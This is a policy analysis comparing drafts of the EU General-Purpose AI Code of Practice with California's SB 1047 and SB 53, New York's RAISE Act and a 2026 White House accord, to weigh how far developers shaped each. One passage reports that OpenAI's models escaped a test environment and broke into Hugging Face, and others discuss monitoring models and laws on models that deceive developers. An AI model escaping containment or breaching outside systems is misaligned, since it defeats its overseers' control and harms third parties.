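The first draft already treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2024), a non-profit, asked the chairs to broaden the risk by dropping the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal". It said the first could lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and it objected to the second because nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to these models. The second draft kept the risk compulsory and retained both qualifiers.

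Google and Microsoft wanted the opposite. Both sent papers to EU governments arguing, in identical words, that this risk belonged among the optional ones. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two competitors had coordinated. A trade association might equally have written the passage for both, which would be much the same as coordinating. The identical words appear in the two lobby papers but not in the code, so this match differs from the one involving the secrecy clause in the data-centre regulation. It shows that the companies were working together, but not who persuaded the chairs.

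The third draft made the change the companies had asked for. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to a narrow reading of the AI Act, in which a risk is systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. Under the new wording, a provider had to consider an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this condition as a loophole, but the phrase comes from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

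The chairs therefore had a plausible legal argument. A small, old model that sorts job applications can discriminate as badly as the newest one, so it is debatable whether discrimination is specific to advanced capabilities. But CDT pointed out that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Some of the Act's negotiators were also unhappy with the drafts as a whole. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "grave concern". The group included Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act.

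The final code partly restores the earlier treatment of discrimination. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, but signatories must also compile a wider list of possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination. They must then analyse each item and decide whether it counts as systemic. The code also lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that could be sources of such risks.

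Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, releases a new model that ranks job applicants. Under the second draft, Marlow would have had to assess the model for large-scale illegal discrimination. Under the final code, it must consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk isn't systemic because older models discriminate just as much, and then assess it no further. The AI Office could challenge that conclusion.

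A study's findings would depend on which draft it compared with the final code. The final code is closer to what Google and Microsoft wanted than the second draft was, but closer to what CDT wanted than the third draft was. The chairs made the change from the third draft to the final code while civil society groups and legislators were complaining loudly, but it is unclear whether the complaints were the reason.

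#### Copyright

Two changes to the copyright duties favoured the companies. The second draft, as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, required "copyright due diligence" on datasets that a provider got from someone else. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof" by making companies show that they had complied. The third draft only required providers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets.

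The phrase "reasonable efforts" had already appeared in the unsigned paper in the German register, which treated the second draft as the current one and recommended that due diligence "should be subject to 'reasonable efforts'". This would be stronger evidence of influence if the phrase were rarer, but lawyers use it constantly, and a drafter who wanted to soften a duty might easily choose it without having read anyone's letter.

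The final code has no separate duty to check datasets from third parties. Signatories promise to use only lawfully accessible material when they crawl the web and to respect machine-readable signals that reserve an author's rights. They must also take steps against infringing outputs and give rights holders a way to complain, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The code's crawling rules would not cover a developer that obtained a library of pirated books without crawling the web, although copyright law would still apply.

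Copyright is stronger evidence of industry influence. The text changed in the same direction in two successive versions, on the subject companies cared about most. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' association, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. An AI governance specialist at a non-profit told the investigators that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The companies have a legal argument here too, since the Act requires only a policy to comply with existing copyright law, which may not include auditing somebody else's dataset.

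### Other explanations for the changes

Several other pressures pushed the code in the same direction in early 2025. The US government was openly hostile to European technology rules. In February, a few weeks before the third draft, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that the EU's regulation could "kill" AI, and President Trump threatened tariffs over European taxes and fines on American technology companies. The US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code, but news of the letter emerged only in late April, so it is unlikely to have caused the changes in the third draft. On discrimination, the final text moved away from what Washington presumably wanted.

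American pressure isn't wholly separate from company pressure. If Google had persuaded the White House to threaten the Commission, and the Commission had yielded, Google would have influenced it indirectly. Corporate Europe Observatory believes something like this happened, but offers no documents showing that a company prompted the letter.

The Commission had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness itself. It had dropped a directive that would have let consumers claim compensation for harm from AI. At the Paris summit, a month before the third draft, the technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", so the chairs knew what sort of text the Commission wanted. As with America's action plan, it is hard to credit companies with persuading officials who were already inclined to agree with them. But Meta and Google had criticised the code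 about a week before Virkkunen's promise, so they may have helped create that preference.

The code also needed developers to sign it. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told the investigators. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. A chair might have cut a duty they thought was right so that Google would sign. That would count as influence, since the text would have been stricter without the threat, but it would have depended little on the provider workshops, because Google could have refused to sign without attending them.

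The threat was weaker than it looks, because a company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act. But if no large developer had followed the code, the AI Office would have had to judge each company's methods separately, with a small staff.

Then there is the chairs' own judgement. In a statement that accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, the safety chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They had drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic risk duties. They also asked the Commission to make clear that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. Anyone who holds that view has a reason to drop discrimination from the compulsory list, whether or not Microsoft asks. (They wrote this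 in July, after months of lobbying, so it doesn't prove what they thought in December.)

On this evidence, developers probably had some influence on the copyright duties, but the chairs could well have made the change on discrimination without them. It's even less clear that special access made the difference in either case, because the documents the investigators obtained were sent to national governments, and companies could have sent them without attending any workshops. The missing minutes would help a great deal, as would the written comments on the second draft. Those comments could show whether national governments or academics asked for the same changes, in which case the companies' letters would matter less.

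### What developers didn't get

Developers also lost some arguments. The unsigned lobby paper opposed mandatory third-party risk assessment, warning that it could expose trade secrets and cause delays. The final code still requires outside evaluators, with exemptions, according to an online encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The lobby paper also objected to numerical performance indicators, with more success. The chairs dropped them but tightened the reporting commitments at the same time, according to *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

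The final safety chapter contains several other demanding provisions. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they release a model and show the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger. The chapter has 10 commitments, down from 16 in the third draft, but the drop alone is little evidence of weaker requirements, because one broad commitment can contain several narrow ones.

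CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The trade association CCIA Europe complained that the code still placed a disproportionate burden on providers, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Trade associations have reason to say this about almost any rule, so this complaint is weak evidence that the code is strict. The provisions are better evidence, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers controlled the drafting.

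Developers may still have got the changes they cared about most and given way on the rest. Many frontier developers already had safety frameworks, so a duty to have one was less of a burden for them than a duty to trace the origin of every dataset.

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and the major Chinese developers haven't signed either. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

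Meta's refusal to sign mainly shows that the companies wanted different things, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to doubt that the industry got its way. Google and Microsoft had attacked the second draft in much the same terms as Meta, which called it "regulatory overreach", but they signed the final version. The changes may have satisfied them, or they may have been bluffing in January, or they may have decided that signing was cheaper than proving compliance separately. xAI's choice fits the view that copyright remained contentious even after two rounds of softening.

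### The consultants

The AI Office also hired a consortium to support the drafting, made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. All three had ties to companies that the code would regulate.

In 2023 Microsoft chose Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot. A year later, while working on the code, Wavestone received a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Together the five would pay CEPS at most €150,000 a year, so Wavestone's and Accenture's commercial relationships are probably the more serious concern.

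The consultants don't seem to have written any of the code. Insiders told the investigators that the consultants managed relations with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The last task matters most because whoever condenses hundreds of submissions can hide a disagreement without meaning to, as Canada's summary of its AI consultation showed. Nobody has produced evidence that these summaries favoured developers, and finding out would require comparing them with the original comments.

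Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was "not illegal" but could be politically problematic. He asked whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to discuss its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not reply.

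In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints of maladministration by EU bodies. They said the Commission had failed to respond to them, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Their complaint relied on the Commission's tender, which barred contractors with conflicting interests that could harm their work (*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet, 2025). They could also cite a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the relevant market.

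No decision on the complaint appears to be public. None of the three open inquiries about AI that Anjinho listed in spring 2026 concerned the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She may have closed the case or never opened an inquiry.

### Using the code since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose AI rules, including through fines, on August 2, 2026. Signatories acting in good faith had a year's grace before then, according to *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, from NEMO, a network of European museum organisations. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine or formal decision involving the code seems to have become public yet, so there is no public record of how strictly the AI Office interprets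 it.

The code's wording will probably matter more now than it did in the first year. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, officials plan to focus on whether signatories follow the code. The code no longer includes a duty concerning third-party datasets, so officials will have less reason to ask Google or OpenAI about them, although a court still could.

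Signatories can also keep discussing what the code means. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), they have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep the code's application consistent. Companies that lost an argument over the drafts could raise it again there as a question of interpretation, and comparing the drafts would not reveal any resulting change in how the code is applied.

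By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, down from 28 in April, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. Eight small organisations, including Lawise and Humane Technology, had left the list and one had joined, but every large developer that had signed remained.

The most direct challenge to the text so far came from a member of the European Parliament, who complained that the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models use, while the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman then opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026, and asked the Commission to address the specific point, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The unsigned lobby paper had called detailed disclosure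 of energy use, among other duties, disproportionate, so the energy provision would be worth tracing through the drafts like the other two.

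## What ends up in the rules that developers help write or endorse?

Companies that comment on AI rules often state broad preferences, such as lighter regulation, which are hard to check against a legal text. In 2024, however, Anthropic sent California legislators a list of specific amendments to SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed. In 2025 the governor signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. The letters and the final law are public, so anyone can check what became of each request.

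### SB 1047 and Anthropic's list

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to take safety measures before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the state could have fined its developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

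In July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic requested. It wanted companies to publish a safety plan and choose what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state would generally be able to penalise companies only for having no plan, ignoring it or lying about it. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a proposed regulator and a duty on cloud companies to check their customers, and to remove contractors from the whistleblower rules.

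Anthropic made a request that closely resembles the invented Marlow's. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident.

But under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would still share liability for a catastrophe if its poor safety plan had contributed, even if somebody else had misused the model. CCIA (2024), a trade association writing for a coalition of opponents, called the bill's liability risks "untenable" because a developer might be held responsible for a model that somebody else had modified.

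Wiener amended the bill in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The amendments also removed the proposed new regulator. Anthropic (2024) then told the governor that the bill was about halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic added that it wasn't certain of this, and that the bill still included the short reporting deadline, the cloud rules and the broad whistleblower protections. CalMatters (2024) nevertheless listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, along with Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

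OpenAI (2024) proposed no amendments. It argued mainly that frontier models raise national security questions, and that the federal government, unlike the states, has the expertise to handle them.

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto gave OpenAI the result it wanted, but he rejected its argument in his veto message. He wrote that he disagreed with those who saw no role for California in addressing national security risks from AI, and that "a California-only approach may well be warranted". He said he objected because the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. That may not have been his real reason, and a year later he signed a law that also concentrated on the largest developers.

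### The working group and the cuts to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to propose a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and was running World Labs, a start-up that builds AI models. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents. It also supported independent evaluation and stronger whistleblower protection.

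Wiener based SB 53 on this report. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, citing the working group's advice, added a provision that would have required developers to get independent audits from 2030.

By September 5, the bill no longer included the audits. The committee's September analysis says that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raising the annual revenue above which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the office would keep the summaries confidential.

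The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. Under the July text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft could lead to safety risks. Under the final text, a developer has to report it only if someone is killed or injured, according to the San Francisco Public Press. But legislators broadened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or injuries to 50.

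Under the signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), $1 million is the maximum penalty for each breach of the law's own duties, such as failing to publish a safety framework or making false statements about it. The law sets no penalty for a disaster itself, so the same news outlet's calculation of $20,000 a life for a disaster with 50 victims is a little misleading. Victims can still sue under ordinary liability law, but SB 53 gives them no new help to do so.

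It is hard to say who was responsible for each cut. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic had given technical assistance, and Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade association for large technology companies. When the reporters asked who had made particular edits, his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details.

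The committee attributes the changes to the opposition, which is better evidence of influence than most legislatures provide. But the opposition was mostly business groups, and the committee doesn't say which group asked for each cut. The governor's office also took part, and because the governor had vetoed the last bill, Wiener had reason to cut whatever he thought might provoke another veto.

### What the opponents didn't get

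Several business groups still opposed the bill after the September cuts. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They objected to requiring companies to explain redactions in their published documents, and to special whistleblower rules for one industry. They also thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error. The legislature passed the September 5 text without making any of these changes.

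They also wanted the law to cover more companies. They argued that small firms can build dangerous models too, and cited the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The request was odd because they had complained that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups. They may have been sincere about the risk, or may have hoped that a broader bill would attract more opponents. The clearest request to put duties on smaller rivals came from the bill's critics rather than from the one developer that endorsed it.

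Some of the recorded opposition was out of date. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) printed an objection from Chamber of Progress to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, although by then the bill used the amount of computing power and a company's revenue. A researcher who compared that objection with the final law could count the change as a win for the association, even though it had proposed a different test, based on what a model can do and how people use it.

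OpenAI took a different approach from the associations. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to recognise the EU's code of practice and OpenAI's testing agreements with the US government as a way of complying with California's rules (OpenAI, 2025). According to PYMNTS, the letter proposed that companies that signed the code be presumed compliant.

The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea. A state office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, and a company that follows it then complies with that part of SB 53. The EU code doesn't qualify, and companies must still publish a safety framework. OpenAI could claim this as a partial success, but the working group had also recommended paying attention to other jurisdictions' thresholds, and avoiding duplicate reports is an obvious idea.

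### Did Anthropic write SB 53?

Anthropic looks like the developer that has been most successful at shaping the rules. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework but doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be. It creates no new regulator and puts no duties on cloud companies. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, or 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger, and the whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. Anthropic had requested nearly all of this in July 2024. Its chief executive has also said that Anthropic proposed an early version of the law's exemption for smaller companies.

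These matches are more informative than the shared topics in the comments on the White House action plan, because the requests were specific and the earlier bill had gone the other way. But each could have another explanation. The fifteen-day deadline may have come from drug regulation, since US drug companies have fifteen days to report serious unexpected side effects and the working group had recommended a reporting system for "adverse events", the term used in medicine. The trade associations also wanted weaker whistleblower rules, so Anthropic may have had little to do with the removal of contractors from those rules.

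The changes also happened at different times. SB 53 already had the 15-day deadline by July 12, 2025, when the associations complained about it, but the bill still protected contractors until the last weeks. If Anthropic influenced both changes, it probably did so on separate occasions. Wiener may simply have kept the 2024 letter and used the suggestions he liked. That would still be influence, but it would have required only a public letter that any organisation could have written, not private access.

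The law also lacks the stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes, that Anthropic had called essential. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that if a law only required transparency, companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 adds no liability, and Wiener advertised this. He ended one message announcing his amendments with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The law does allow fines for companies that ignore their own plans, but a company can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

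Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on the Monday after the September amendments. KQED described it as the first large AI company to do so. Given the timing, the amendments may have won Anthropic over, or it may have decided to back a bill that was likely to pass with or without its support. The text was already finished, so the endorsement can't have shaped it, although the prospect of an endorsement might have.

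Support is also poor evidence of authorship because many other organisations supported the bill. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, sponsored it. The supporters included the University of California, several unions and the District Council of Iron Workers, which presumably did not help draft the definition of a frontier model. The groups that opposed the bill probably changed more of its final text than most of the groups that supported it, so looking only at endorsers would miss much of industry's influence.

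### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. It kept the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had disliked in California and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. According to the San Francisco Public Press, developers would also have had to report incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The bill would have let state officials read most of what a company had blacked out of its published safety plan, a right that SB 53 does not give California.

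Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York made the same tenfold cut in fines as California. This suggests that legislators in both states faced similar pressure, or that Hochul treated California's law as a ceiling for her own. New York's 72-hour deadline shows that a state could pass a frontier AI law without giving developers 15 days.

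Illinois then went further than both on audits. Its SB 315, from July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. California had dropped the same requirement ten months earlier, so the opposition in 2025 mostly delayed audits.

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic backed. Their backing of AB 1405 is weak evidence that they had come to support compulsory audits. An earlier version, analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and describe their methods, but only for audits that some other state law required. SB 53 doesn't require any, so a developer could have supported that version without accepting an audit of its own models.

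Such a register could still matter if the state later requires audits of frontier models, because it would already have a list of auditors and rules for them. Companies that help write those rules now could influence what an audit involves before audits become mandatory.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains the clearest joint promise on audits by all the big American developers. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company should monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't break into outside systems. An internal team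 should check that these controls work, and an independent outsider should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord goes further on audits than SB 53, which only requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. But it leaves open who the auditor is and what counts as passing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. Presumably each company will hire its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, but without the laws and professional rules that apply to accountants. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, so the companies being audited will have a large say in what auditors look for.

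Less is known about who was consulted. NDTV says President Trump brokered the accord with top technology leaders, and neither its report nor Infosecurity Magazine's mentions a public comment period. A voluntary accord needs the companies' consent, so some private negotiation was inevitable, but that doesn't mean nobody else could have seen a draft.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

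California's law could give some of these promises legal force in the meantime. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes and must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Marlow, the invented developer, wrote an annual outside audit into its framework and then skipped it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The accord alone would allow no penalty. A company could avoid this risk by leaving the accord's promises out of its framework.

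The follow-up has mostly been on matters that the accord doesn't cover. At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force agreed to develop ways for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, according to NDTV. It did not discuss new laws or rules. The accounts of this meeting and of the later talks on incident reports and carrying out the accord don't mention a completed audit.

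### Are endorsed rules weaker?

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | The quality of a safety plan would affect it | Nothing added | State fines only | Nothing added |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Not required, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors | Not required | Promised, with no set auditor or method |
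| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Within 72 hours | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who deal with the most serious risks | Employees and contractors, in the California committee's summary of the 2025 bill | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million; amended to $1 million and $3 million | None |

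Developers' support has grown as the penalties have shrunk. Musk was the only head of a major developer who clearly backed SB 1047, and Anthropic was the only large developer to publicly endorse SB 53 before it passed. All five signed the accord, even though its provisions on audits and board oversight go further than SB 53's. Developers therefore seem to object less to a rule's requirements than to the state's power to punish them for falling short. But this is only a handful of measures over two years, and the companies' views also changed in that time for other reasons, including a series of embarrassing incidents in 2026.

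A weaker rule isn't always worse, and Anthropic could be right that 72 hours is too short. Engineers who are still stopping a break-in may have little useful to tell a state office. But SB 53 largely answers this objection by letting a company correct its report later. A developer could send a few sentences after three days and the full account when it had one. The same answer applies to the trade associations' complaint that even 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts.

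There is better evidence that developers endorse rules they already follow. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The bill's sponsors said its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, said the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law. This description of the bill is probably accurate, since its endorser, sponsors and author all gave it.

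Such a law can still be useful. A company that publishes a safety plan voluntarily can stop whenever a rival pulls ahead, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for supporting SB 53. The law also created duties that voluntary commitments hadn't, such as reporting incidents to the state. But when a developer supports a rule that mostly describes its current behaviour, its support shows that the rule is practical for that company and is little evidence of whether the rule is strict enough.

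#### Rules that burden rivals

SB 53 exempts start-ups from its full requirements, so any burden on rivals would fall mainly on other large developers. The San Francisco Public Press found that only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were large enough to be subject to those requirements. The five may not have been equally prepared, since Anthropic complained in 2024 that some companies still had no safety policy or were vague about it.

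In late August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez says that OpenAI had lobbied against the law in 2025, but the company's strategy chief has said that it never opposed it.

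Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these duties could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies that can't afford them, but he also thought the protections might be necessary. His worry depends on California extending the duties to firms below the $500 million threshold, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have requested. Kimura's company specialises in AI control systems, so he has a stake in such a rule, though he might be expected to gain from it.

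The effect on large rivals is easier to see. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Once it had adopted them, a law requiring Google and Meta to do the same would remove a competitive disadvantage, and might be good for everyone else too. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and asking for regulation after a public failure is a fairly easy way to look responsible.

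The Hugging Face incident is also a good test of the weakest part of SB 53, its definition of a reportable incident. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there were no reports of either. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer, but that clause requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe and exempts some tests. New York's original wording would have made it harder for a developer to argue that it had nothing to report. The legislature narrowed the definition to meet industry's objections, and within a year one of the most serious known incidents may have fallen outside it.

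#### Which industry?

The companies wanted incompatible things, so "industry influence" is too broad a label for all of this. Anthropic saw SB 1047's approach to liability as a main benefit of the bill, while CCIA considered it a main defect. The associations wanted SB 53 to cover small developers, and Anthropic wanted to exempt them. Google took no public position on SB 53, but Gizmodo notes that associations with Google, Amazon and Meta among their members opposed it.

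OpenAI's proposal that California accept the EU code in place of its own requirements would have divided the five largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in full, so they could have relied on it instead of meeting a second set of duties. Meta refused to sign, so it would have had to meet California's requirements separately. A legislator who granted OpenAI's request hoping to help the industry would not have helped Meta.
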